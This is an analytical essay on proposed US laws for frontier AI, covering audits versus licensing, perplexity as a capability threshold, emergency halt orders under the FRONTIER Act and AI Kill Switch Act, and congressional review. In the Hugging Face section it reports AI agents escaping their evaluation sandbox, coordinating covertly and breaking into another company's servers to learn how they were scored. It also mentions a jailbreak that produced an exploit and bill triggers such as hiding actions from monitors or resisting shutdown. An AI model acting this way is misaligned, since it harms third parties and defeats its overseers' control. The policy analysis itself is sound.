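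If an agency's failure to respond in time counts as approval, a developer gains by handing over its model late, so the review period should start only when the application is complete. The agency could then stall by calling every application incomplete, so it also needs a deadline for saying what is missing.

Renewals need a separate rule. Mark and Scher would let licences lapse if they are not renewed in time, to avoid giving developers an indefinite entitlement. An agency with a backlog could then take a widely used model offline without ever ruling on its renewal. The Administrative Procedure Act already prevents this for continuing activities by keeping the old licence in force until the agency decides, provided the holder applied for renewal in time.

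Under section 5 of the FRONTIER Act, a missed deadline never delays a release. A late developer risks fines and a late IVO risks its licence, but the model stays on sale. Delay by the government could be more serious, because the duty to hire an IVO begins a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with capacity to take on the work. If the Commerce Department never licensed such an IVO, the duty would never begin.

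Model approval also requires many more decisions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, and by 18 November it had listed GPT-6.2 in eight variants on one platform, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). An agency would have to decide whether the eight variants needed one application or eight. Regular audits don't require this decision, but a generation of models could come out between two six-monthly reports. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this delay by letting the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time, including after a substantial change to a model.

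If an agency refuses approval, the developer can ask a court to review the decision. An unfavourable audit is only a private organisation's opinion. The developer can answer it in writing, but section 5 provides no appeal. An IVO that lost its licence would have a more conventional case against the government. People who fear a model have less recourse than developers or IVOs. They could try to challenge an approval, but they might struggle to show a court that it had injured them. If the release needs no approval, there may be no decision to challenge.

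Auditing the developer is the better default for hosted models, because the company can correct a mistake after release and the government doesn't have to process every update. It is a poor safeguard for open weights. The FRONTIER Act treats publishing a model's weights as a substantial modification that calls for a new risk assessment, but the developer may publish its report at the same time as the weights, and a referral 72 hours later could not get them back. Congress could therefore require consent before a developer publishes the weights of its most capable models and rely on audits for the rest.

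### Could perplexity serve as a published criterion?

Both designs need a measure of capability that developers and officials can apply in advance. OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory, "capability-based" national regulation (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). The FRONTIER Act uses computing power as its measure, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Under Secretary could raise that number but not lower it, which is odd because training keeps getting more efficient.

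On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Before each token (a word or part of one), a model gives every possible token a probability. If the *N* tokens that actually follow had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

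loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ), and perplexity = e^loss.

A lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI measures it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, on internal code that it has kept out of the training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, so on average it was as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens (a perplexity of 2.7). GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

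Laboratories would adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and would not cross one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea eight days later in *People must remain in control of the future*. Their post does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

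Perplexity is attractive to a regulator because it is a single number that a developer can calculate before finishing the model, and because it falls when engineers find a more efficient way to train, even if they use no more computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for one measure among several. The post quotes a member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right metric but thought it much better than computing power alone.

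In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees serious drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the later training stage where developers reward a model for good answers. By Anthropic's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. A limit on loss would encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

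Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to estimate how much this matters. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the leading closed models behaved the same way, a limit on perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is far from sure that they would, especially if a limit left laboratories with no other way to improve.

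The laboratories' scores are not comparable either, because each company tests its models on its own code. An IVO could fix this by testing every model on the same unpublished text and replacing the text regularly. Approving a model because its loss was above a limit would still be unwise, since reinforcement learning after the measurement might have made it much more capable. A published loss figure would work better as a trigger for closer review, and approval would then depend on tests of the finished model and its safeguards. Auditors would also have to judge whether the developer could monitor the model well enough to be allowed past the limit, and OpenAI has not yet proposed a comparable number for monitoring.

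## The case for emergency halts under fixed rules

If developers can release models without a permit, officials need a way to halt a model quickly when an audit, an accident or an attack shows that it is dangerous. Supporters of emergency powers would let officials halt a model on a preliminary judgement, but the order would expire unless officials could justify it. In the first hours of a crisis, officials may have little more than one alarming test result. After a month, they have had time to run more tests and read the developer's reply, so the law can reasonably require a stronger justification.

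Two bills from July 2026 would let a federal official order an emergency halt. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue a first order that would expire within 45 days, but developers usually couldn't challenge it in court before then. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order with no expiry date, but developers could go to court much sooner.

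### Acting first and hearing the company afterwards

The Due Process Clause normally requires the government to give people a hearing before it takes their property. Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts have decided how much of a hearing is due, and when, by weighing three factors: the private interest at stake; the risk of a mistake and how far extra procedure would reduce it; and the government's interest, including the burden of that procedure.

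George Eldridge lost his disability benefits. The government let him reply in writing but would hold a full hearing only after the payments stopped, and people in his position typically waited more than a year for a decision. The Supreme Court accepted this because the question was mainly medical, doctors' reports could usually settle it, and Eldridge would get back pay if he won.

A developer whose model is halted has a stronger claim to an early hearing in some respects. Experts disagree more about AI tests than doctors do about back problems, and the developer knows the model best, so its reply is likely to prevent mistakes. Neither July bill would compensate it for a mistaken halt. But the government's interest is also far greater if a model might help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack before a hearing could finish. The argument for halting a model before a hearing therefore depends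 on urgency, and a good statute would require officials to explain why they could not wait.

The closest precedent is *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), in which the Supreme Court upheld a 1977 law that required federal inspectors to stop work at a coal mine immediately if it put the public in imminent danger. The order expired after 30 days unless the government held an informal hearing near the mine. The operator could also ask for temporary relief, which officials had to grant or refuse within five days, and could then go to court. Mine operators pointed to inspectors' orders that reviewers had later overturned, but the Court replied that some mistakes do not make a whole procedure unfair.

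Two other cases show how soon the later hearing and decision must come. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after a drug test on his horse. The Court allowed the state to suspend him first, but found a violation because the law did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards, so he could have served the entire suspension before anyone decided his case. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court allowed the FDIC up to 90 days to decide a suspended bank president's case. One reason was that a grand jury, which is independent of the agency, had already found grounds to indict him.

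Congress therefore has broad latitude to let officials halt a model before hearing from its developer. A short order that expires before any review can occur poses a harder constitutional problem.

### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the text before the U.S. House of Representatives lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, internal use or deployment of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute to the risk by giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as extortion without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the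 control of its developer or user.

The bill's definition of "imminent" covers a "present or impending catastrophic risk", so the risk has to be close, but the harm could be a long way off. Suppose a model could help a group make a pathogen, but the work would take two years. The risk exists today, so the Secretary could arguably halt the model today without first giving its developer a hearing. The mining law in *Hodel* had a stricter definition, covering only conditions that could reasonably be expected to cause substantial physical harm before anyone could fix them. Congress could use the same test here.

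#### The provisional order

The Secretary starts with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard, unless the danger is too imminent. If the Secretary skips this step, they must explain why in writing with the order and promptly afterwards give the developer a chance to fix the problem.

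The bill does not require written notice or set a minimum notice period. In June, Anthropic and the administration disagreed about whether informal conversations had given the company fair warning, and they could have the same argument under section 8. Requiring at least 24 hours' written notice, with the same exception for emergencies, would settle most such disputes.

Each order must describe the conduct that creates the risk, the restrictions, the timetable for complying and the criteria for lifting the order. If the developer could remove the danger, the order must describe how. The Secretary can limit an order to particular users, purposes or channels, or make it apply only while specified safeguards are missing. For example, an order could stop a model from running cyberattack exercises on a networked computer without restricting the public version. The order would automatically cover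 later versions that the developer made by modifying the model's weights or by training largely on its outputs.

The developer has 10 days to apply for an expedited hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The government bears the burden of proof, but it needs only "adequate evidence". The bill does not define this phrase, but federal contracting rules for suspending a supplier use it to mean enough information to support a reasonable belief. The Secretary may also choose the hearing officer, so the department that halted the model would judge whether the halt was justified.

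The hearing provision requires the Secretary to give the developer "all information" behind the order, with no exception for classified material. This goes further than *Ralls v. CFIUS*, which required disclosure of only the unclassified evidence. An official who relied on an intercepted message would have to show it to the company, leave it out of the case, or hope that a court read an exception into the bill. Some officials would probably prefer to use a different law. Giving the company an unclassified summary and a judge the full evidence would better protect the source and give officials less reason to avoid section 8.

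#### How an order ends

Unless the Secretary issues a final order first, a provisional order lapses 45 days after service or, if the developer applies for a hearing, seven days after the decision, whichever is earlier. For example, if a developer applies on day 1 and gets a decision on day 31, the order lapses on day 38.

A final order needs a full written finding that states the facts and the main reasons. If the developer applied for a hearing, the order also needs a decision on that application. If an official ignores the application, no final order can be issued and the halt ends on day 45. The Secretary can't issue another provisional order against substantially the same activity unless the facts have materially changed. Government delay therefore favours the developer, which is rare in American regulatory procedure.

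Final orders last 90 days. The Secretary can renew them for up to 90 days at a time, and the bill sets no limit on the number of renewals, but each one requires a new finding based on current facts. The developer does not get another hearing at renewal. It can ask at any time for the order to be lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. The Secretary must lift an order once the developer has met the criteria stated in it or the danger has passed.

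The bill could discourage the department from publishing its methods for assessing the risk. A final order must rest on a technical assessment only if the Secretary has published such methods, in which case the assessment must apply them. The current administration already keeps its testing framework private, and this clause would give its successors another reason to do the same. Congress could remove the incentive by requiring an assessment in every case.

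#### Who finds out, and who can review it

The Secretary must send each order to four congressional committees within three days, with the reasons and, if needed, a classified annex. The Secretary must also publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, with redactions for security and trade secrets, but does not have to publish provisional orders. If a provisional order lapses, the public may never learn from the government that it existed.

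A developer can't normally ask a court to review a provisional order until the Secretary replaces it with a final one. It can then sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within 10 days. The order stays in force meanwhile unless the judge suspends it, which the judge can do only if the order is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. A company that ignores an order risks a penalty of $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violates one risks up to ten years in prison.

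### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would allow the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, to issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. An incident qualifies if a system's unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. It also qualifies, even if nobody is harmed, if the system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down, hides an action or capability from a monitor, or pursues a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended.

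This trigger is both broader and narrower than the one in section 8. Read literally, it covers a coding agent that conceals a failed test from a monitoring tool, and the only protection against a drastic response is that the order must be proportionate to the incident. But it does not cover a model that could explain how to build a biological weapon and has behaved as its developer intended, so officials would have to wait until something had gone wrong.

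The bill applies to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems they host or offer through a programming interface, if the computing power to develop the system would cost more than $100 million. Within 90 days of enactment, the department would have to write rules requiring these companies to be able to stop a model, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. When writing the rules, it would have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model down, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Section 8 has no such requirement, and it should, because a sudden halt could be dangerous if a hospital or a power company relied on the model.

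A company that receives an order has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and must comply in the meantime. The department has five days to answer, and its silence counts as a refusal. The company can petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. The bill's wording doesn't require the company to ask for reconsideration first, so it might be able to go to court on the first day.

The bill gives the company few other protections. It does not require a warning, a hearing, or written reasons addressed to the company. Congress gets a report, but the bill sets no deadline for it. The order has no expiry date, and the department has no duty to lift it once the danger has passed. Suppose an order is reasonable when the department issues it but unnecessary six months later. By then the 60 days are over, so the company would have to ask the department to withdraw the order. If the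 department refused, the company would have to try to persuade a court that the refusal was a new decision open to challenge.

### Day by day

The following timeline assumes that the developer and the government each use all the time available, and that the Commerce Secretary issues a final order on the last possible day.

| Day | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Provisional order takes effect | Order takes effect; the company may be able to petition the D.C. Circuit |
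| 2 | | Last day to seek reconsideration |
| 3 | Committees of Congress must have the order | |
| 7 | | Answer due; silence counts as refusal |
| 10 | Last day to apply for a hearing | |
| 40 | Hearing decision due | |
| 45 | Provisional order lapses, or a final order replaces it and the developer can sue | |
| 55 | Court must have set a schedule, if the developer sued on day 45 | |
| 60 | | Last day to petition the D.C. Circuit |
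| 135 | Final order lapses unless renewed | Order still in force |

A single law could combine the better features of the two bills by having a halt order lapse after 45 days and allowing court review from the first week.

### The June restriction under section 8

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic the export-control letter on 12 June and lifted the last controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the letter. If Lutnick had used section 8, he would first have had to determine that the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The known evidence was a jailbreak that led Fable 5 to find several software flaws and write one demonstration exploit. That seems far from showing a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, though the government may have had other evidence.

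Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models could do the same. It is unclear how much this would help under Section 8. The definition of catastrophic risk covers assistance with weapons only if it is "not publicly available", and Anthropic could argue that anyone could already get this assistance from its small Haiku model. But a separate exclusion for public information applies only if the information is available from a source "other than a foundation model", the bill's term for a general-purpose model. The government could cite this wording to argue that Congress did not want one model's abilities to excuse another's. Congress should settle this in the bill's text, since a developer whose model has been halted will often point to what a rival's model can do.

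If Lutnick had made the determination anyway, the deadlines would hardly have shortened the halt. If Anthropic had applied for a hearing on the night of 12 June, the decision would have been due by 12 July. If it had waited until the last day, 22 June, the decision would have been due by 22 July, and the order would have lapsed on 27 July. Lutnick could have kept both models offline until 30 June, as he did, without deciding the hearing or issuing a final order. A court ordinarily could not have reviewed his action in that time.

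Anthropic's quickest option under section 8 would have been to apply to have the order lifted. If it had applied on the first night, Lutnick would have had to answer by 26 June, the same day he partly restored Mythos 5.

Section 8 would also have improved the process. Anthropic would have received the basis for the order in writing, along with a description of what would end it. Four congressional committees would have received the reasons by 15 June, three days before four House members wrote to Lutnick asking for them. Because an order must include a timetable for complying, Anthropic might have had time to work out how to block foreign users without switching the models off for everyone.

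### Orders that no court could review

Under section 8, the courts can't review a provisional order "before a final order has been issued", so if the Secretary never issues a final order, they can never review the provisional one. A developer whose model earns $10 million a day could lose 45 days of sales, or $450 million, with no chance to argue in court that the Secretary had misread the statute, ignored the evidence or skipped the required notice.

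Another clause lets a developer sue over any restriction on these grounds that officials did not impose "in accordance with this section", which seems to cover a provisional order issued without the required notice. A court would probably still dismiss such a suit, because the ban on reviewing provisional orders is more specific and its only stated exception is for constitutional claims.

The constitutional exception is also narrow, preserving only claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the bill, violates the Constitution. A developer could therefore argue on the first day that section 8 denies due process, and *Barchi* would support that argument because the order might expire before any decision. But the exception does not seem to cover a claim that a particular order punished a company for criticising the administration, because that claim challenges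 the Secretary's conduct rather than the statute. In the Pentagon dispute, a judge suspended the government's measures 17 days after Anthropic brought that kind of claim. Under the wording of section 8, Anthropic might have had to wait 45 days. A court might still hear the case, because judges are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims, but the company could not count on that.

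Criminal penalties make the gap worse. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), the Supreme Court held that the government can't treat an agency's decision as conclusive proof of an element of a crime if the defendant never had a meaningful chance of court review. An executive who defied a provisional order might therefore have a good defence, but few will want to risk ten years in prison to test it.

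Congress could let the district court review an emergency order after 14 days, keep the order in force while the judge considers it, and allow a ruling even after the order has lapsed. There is a respectable argument for the delay, since the evidence may be incomplete in the first week and a judge who suspended the order by mistake could put a dangerous model back in the hands of millions of people. Later review would carry less of that risk because the order would stay in force while the court considered it, and section 8 already requires judges to defer to the Secretary unless the order is arbitrary or unlawful. The prospect of review would also give the Secretary a reason to be careful from the first day.

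### Orders that rest on another ground

An exclusivity clause also makes Section 8 the only lawful way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the clause as applying to "any federal actor", and the bill's text expressly includes the president. A restriction that breaks this rule is unenforceable, and the developer can sue immediately.

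The clause applies only when officials act "in whole or in substantial part" because of an imminent catastrophic risk. In his June letter, Lutnick cited laws meant to keep technology from an adversary's military intelligence and did not mention such a risk. If the FRONTIER Act had already been law, he could have sent the same letter and argued that the clause did not apply.

A court could examine whether the stated reason was the real one. An export-control letter might fail if officials' emails showed that fear of a devastating cyberattack was a substantial part of their motive. But the developer would need those emails, and a letter that gives no explanation leaves the developer little basis for a challenge.

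The clause also gives officials the most freedom when the danger is least urgent. A Secretary who believes that a catastrophe is close must give reasons, hold a hearing and accept a deadline, while one who has only a general worry about national security can use export controls without doing any of this. Congress could fix this by applying the clause to any federal order, issued on safety or security grounds, that in practice makes a model unavailable to Americans. Ordinary export controls, such as a ban on sales to a hostile army, would continue as before.

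State governments could still seek their own halts, since the clause binds only federal officials. Florida is already trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new audit, disclosure and incident-reporting duties on developers, but would preserve states' generally applicable laws. Florida could probably still ask a judge to stop a developer under such a law, although an order requiring outside audits might conflict with the federal rules.

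### The Hugging Face incident under both bills

The July break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test of both triggers because the attackers were AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating. METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

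*House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) connects the AI Kill Switch Act to this incident. But the bill might not have covered it, because a covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, so OpenAI could argue that everything they did was part of a test.

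The government's best answer is that the agents' activity no longer counted as testing once they reached another company's servers. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a "controlled environment", and OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's live systems. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could rely on that phrase instead. The drafters probably did not have the escape in mind, because the text has a drafting date of 13 July and Representative Erin Houchin said on 23 July that the escape had happened "just this week".

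The exclusion sensibly aims to let developers provoke bad behaviour in a laboratory without fearing a shutdown order, since that fear would make them test less. An amendment could still protect this testing by excluding only conduct that stays inside the test environment.

If the incident did qualify, the agents' conduct would match the bill's description fairly well, since they pursued a goal that OpenAI had not intended. It is less obvious what the department could usefully order. Cutting off ChatGPT's customers would not have made OpenAI's evaluations safer. A proportionate order would have had to address the evaluations themselves, perhaps by requiring OpenAI to stop running them on machines with a route to the internet. The Secretary could probably have ordered this, because the bill allows measures that it does not list. But a company has 15 days to report an incident, which is a long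 time if its agents are still active.

Section 8 suits the incident better in one way and worse in another. It covers development and internal use, does not exclude testing, and would have let the Secretary suspend that type of evaluation alone. The agents escaped their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack with apparently no meaningful human oversight, and the definition of catastrophic risk includes both. OpenAI would also have had to report a loss of control within 72 hours.

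But a loss of control would not have justified an emergency order unless the Secretary also found a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The break-in itself caused nothing close to that much harm. The finding can concern future harm, so the Secretary could reason that hundreds of cooperating agents that had broken into one company might break into a hospital network the following week. Property includes intangible property, so the theft of a valuable model's weights could also count. A preliminary determination on these grounds seems defensible, but a final order would be harder to support if OpenAI had by then isolated its evaluations properly.

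Neither bill handles this case well, though emergency powers should cover cases like it. Congress could add a lower tier to section 8 that lets the Secretary, after a confirmed escape, suspend the activity that led to it. The suspension would last perhaps 14 days, while the developer showed that it had fixed the fault, and the Secretary would not have to predict a catastrophe. The public product would stay online unless it had the same fault.

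### What sponsors and critics want

Representative Ted Lieu says the AI Kill Switch Act is meant to prevent AI systems from causing "catastrophic harm", Roll Call reports. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors emphasise predictability as much as danger. Jay Obernolte, its Republican sponsor, promises developers "clear rules of the road", and Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic cosponsor, calls the situation "a four-alarm fire" and the bill imperfect (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*). A month later, Subramanyam was seeking a committee vote in September and new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). That language might close the gap between a confirmed escape and an emergency order.

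In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, says the revised bill is the strongest AI safety proposal so far. Purser had concerns about an earlier draft and still wants changes to the text, but praises the bill's auditing provisions and narrower limits on state law.

In October Anthropic reportedly gave lawmakers its own draft bill, which would let the government act against advanced models only when they pose imminent, catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that critics called the proposal autocratic and said it would let technology companies dictate acceptable body counts. The same complaint about a high threshold would apply to section 8, where a foreseeable risk to 40 people is not enough for a halt.

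This objection is fair to the extent that no other law would protect those 40 people. But the threshold for emergency orders only sets when officials may act before hearing the company, and doesn't imply that smaller harms are acceptable. Smaller dangers call for a slower procedure with a hearing first, which neither July bill provides for a model already on sale. The critics have found a real gap, but lowering the emergency threshold would be a poor way to fill it because officials could then act before hearing the company in many more cases.

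Neither bill obliges officials to use the power. Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act requires licensed auditors to refer imminent catastrophic risks to the Commerce Secretary, but the Secretary only has to consider an order. The Secretary must consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security, who would presumably know more about the models, but doesn't need that official's agreement. A Secretary close to a company could decline to halt a dangerous model without having to explain why. Requiring a written answer to every auditor's referral, with a copy to Congress, would make such neglect easier to detect.

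Lau and colleagues report that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September and joined Anthropic in pledging to slow development. Voluntary pauses are welcome because a company can act on knowledge that officials lack, but they are less dependable when a rival continues, and the company can end them at any time.

Neither bill had become law by early December. The House referred the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. On 19 November, Rep. Sara Jacobs' office announced the outline of the SAFE AI Act (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*,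 2026). The draft of that act also contains emergency halting orders. Bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

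## The case for review by the legislature

A court can decide whether an official who halted a model followed the law, but not whether the halt was a good idea. The Center for American Progress thinks Congress should help decide the second question. Its proposal would give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict models, but the government would have to disclose each restriction, developers could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to override it.

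The override would apply "regardless of the authority used" and would cover both open-weight and hosted models. This is broader than the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause, which officials might avoid by citing export controls instead of a catastrophic risk. But the override could still miss a request like the one to OpenAI in June, because if a company agrees to a narrower launch, Congress has no order to overturn. The duty to disclose would therefore have to cover requests too. The center also doesn't specify how Congress would vote, and the Constitution rules out the easiest method.

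### Why elected members should have a say

Deciding whether to release a model involves technical questions, such as whether it can write a working exploit, and political ones, such as how much risk of a cyberattack the country should accept in return for the model's benefits and who should get the model first. The center argues that frontier models may soon be the most valuable economic, security and information tool in the world, and that no president should control their release alone.

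It describes two hypothetical abuses that officials could commit in secret under the present arrangement. Before an election, an administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner and leave out the Democratic National Committee. Or a president could hold back one company's model while a competitor, perhaps one in which the president's family had invested, released its own.

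Congress could forbid both abuses by statute and leave enforcement to judges, who are better at finding out whether a particular list of partners was chosen corruptly. The better reason to involve Congress is that a decision can be lawful and honest but still too important for officials to make alone. For example, officials might conclude that a model is too dangerous for the public and allow only the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and 30 large companies to use it for 18 months. A judge might well find this reasonable under a statute about catastrophic risk. But the restriction would give those organisations a large advantage over everyone else, and voters could fairly expect their representatives to have agreed to it.

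### The legislative veto and *INS v. Chadha*

For half a century, the legislative veto gave Congress a simple way to supervise powers it had delegated. The law granting a power also allowed one chamber, both chambers or even a single committee to cancel particular uses of it without the president's signature. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026) traces the first legislative veto to 1932, when President Hoover offered it as a concession in exchange for authority to reorganise the government. Within a year, Hoover was questioning whether it was constitutional.

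The device spread anyway. A count later quoted by the Supreme Court and reprinted by Open Casebook found 295 such provisions in 196 statutes between 1932 and 1975. Only five of those statutes dated from the 1930s, while 89 were from 1970 to 1975.

The legislative veto lost its legal force in a case about Jagdish Rai Chadha, a Kenyan-born student with a British passport who stayed in the United States after his visa expired in 1972. Chadha admitted that the government could deport him, but an immigration judge suspended the deportation because he was of good character and would suffer extreme hardship. The law let either chamber of Congress cancel a suspension. On 12 December 1975 Representative Joshua Eilberg introduced a resolution against Chadha and five other people, and the House passed it four days later. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, the resolution had not been printed or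 made available to other members, and as far as the record showed, the House relied on what Eilberg said on the floor. The Court was not sure that Eilberg had understood what the resolution would do.

In 1983 the Court held the veto unconstitutional. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that the House had changed Chadha's legal rights, since he would have stayed in the country if it had not voted. Changing the rights of people outside Congress in this way is legislation, which the Constitution requires both chambers to pass (bicameralism) and then send to the president to sign or veto (presentment). Once Congress had delegated the decision to the Attorney General, it had to abide by the result until it changed the law.

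Justice Byron White, dissenting, thought the ruling left Congress with a "Hobson's choice". Congress could refuse to delegate and try to write laws detailed enough for endless special circumstances, or delegate and hand its lawmaking role to the executive. Agencies already make binding rules without a vote of either chamber, so White did not see why blocking an agency's decision should always take a full act of Congress.

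White's dilemma is serious for AI, because nobody can list in advance every capability that might justify a halt. But Congress can't escape the ruling by changing the form of the veto. Two weeks after *Chadha*, the Court extended the ruling to vetoes by both chambers. In 1991 it struck down a board of nine members of Congress, nominally serving in their "individual capacities", who could veto decisions about Washington's airports.

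A legislative veto in an AI statute could leave Congress worse off than no veto. When courts strike down a veto, they usually leave the rest of the statute in force, as the Supreme Court did in *Chadha* and again in *Alaska Airlines v. Brock* (1987). If Congress let the Commerce Secretary halt deployments only because it had kept a veto, it could lose the veto while the Secretary kept the power. Congress could add a clause voiding the halt power if courts strike down the veto, but then a halted company could eliminate that power entirely by challenging the veto.

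Congress still writes legislative vetoes. The Congressional Research Service cites a survey that found nearly 1,000 new ones between the *Chadha* ruling and the end of 2013. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Dead Letter Live Practice* argues that the most important kind, which requires a committee's approval, still works in practice. Agencies need money from Congress every year, so they have good reason to keep the committees happy. An appropriations committee could use the same leverage over CAISI's testing of models. The result would be another private arrangement among a few people, which is what critics dislike about the current system.

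### Voting on one company's model

Justice Lewis Powell agreed that the House had acted unlawfully but would have decided the case on narrower grounds. In his view, the House had behaved like a court when it judged that six particular people did not meet a legal standard, but it had not followed the rules and procedures that bind a court. He recalled the founders' fear of exposing one person's rights to the "tyranny of shifting majorities".

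The same concern arises if Congress votes on one company's model. Suppose it had voted in June on whether to keep Fable 5 offline. Members would have had to decide whether Amazon's jailbreak gave attackers anything that weaker models did not. Anthropic would have had no right to answer the evidence. A senator who resented the company's quarrel with the Pentagon could have voted on that basis without giving a reason. A court can set aside an agency's order for ignoring the evidence, but it does not hold legislation to that standard.

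A joint resolution signed by the president satisfies the majority opinion in *Chadha* but does not address Powell's concern. The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a named person without a trial, but this ban probably would not stop Congress from keeping a model offline. In 2018 the D.C. Circuit upheld a law that barred federal agencies from using software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company, because the law aimed to protect government networks rather than punish the company. In 2024 the same court rejected TikTok's attainder challenge to the law that required its Chinese owner to sell it.

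The most troubling vote Congress could take is one to impose or extend a halt on a named model. It should do so, if at all, only after the developer has had a hearing and a court has had the chance to review the facts. A vote on the general threshold for halting models is less troubling because it does not single out a developer, although there are so few frontier laboratories that everyone will know whom it affects. A vote to end a halt is also less troubling because it takes nothing from the halted company, though it may be unfair to a rival whose model is still offline.

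### Notice and waiting periods

The mildest lawful form of review requires the executive to tell Congress what it has done, as both July bills would. In *Chadha* the Court named formal reporting requirements among the tools Congress may use. Once they have a report, members can ask questions, hold hearings or start work on a bill. But officials can neglect to report. The National Emergencies Act requires the president to report emergency spending to Congress every six months. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told a Senate committee that the executive branch seemed to have stopped sending these reports more than 20 years earlier, except for emergencies that rest solely on the main sanctions law (*Statement of Elizabeth Goitein*, 2024).

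Congress can go further and require officials to report a decision, then wait before putting it into effect. The Congressional Research Service sees no constitutional problem with a fixed waiting period that applies to every decision. A delay that members could impose at will is legally riskier. When Congress replaced the airport board's veto with a power to delay plans while Congress considered them, the D.C. Circuit struck down that power too.

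Arms sales are probably the closest parallel to model releases, since each sale involves a named buyer and a security judgement, often based on secret evidence. Under the Arms Export Control Act, the president must notify Congress of a large government-to-government sale 30 days before making the formal offer, or 15 days if the buyer is a NATO member or one of a few other allies. Congress can use that time to pass a joint resolution of disapproval. The president can skip the wait by declaring that an emergency requires the sale.

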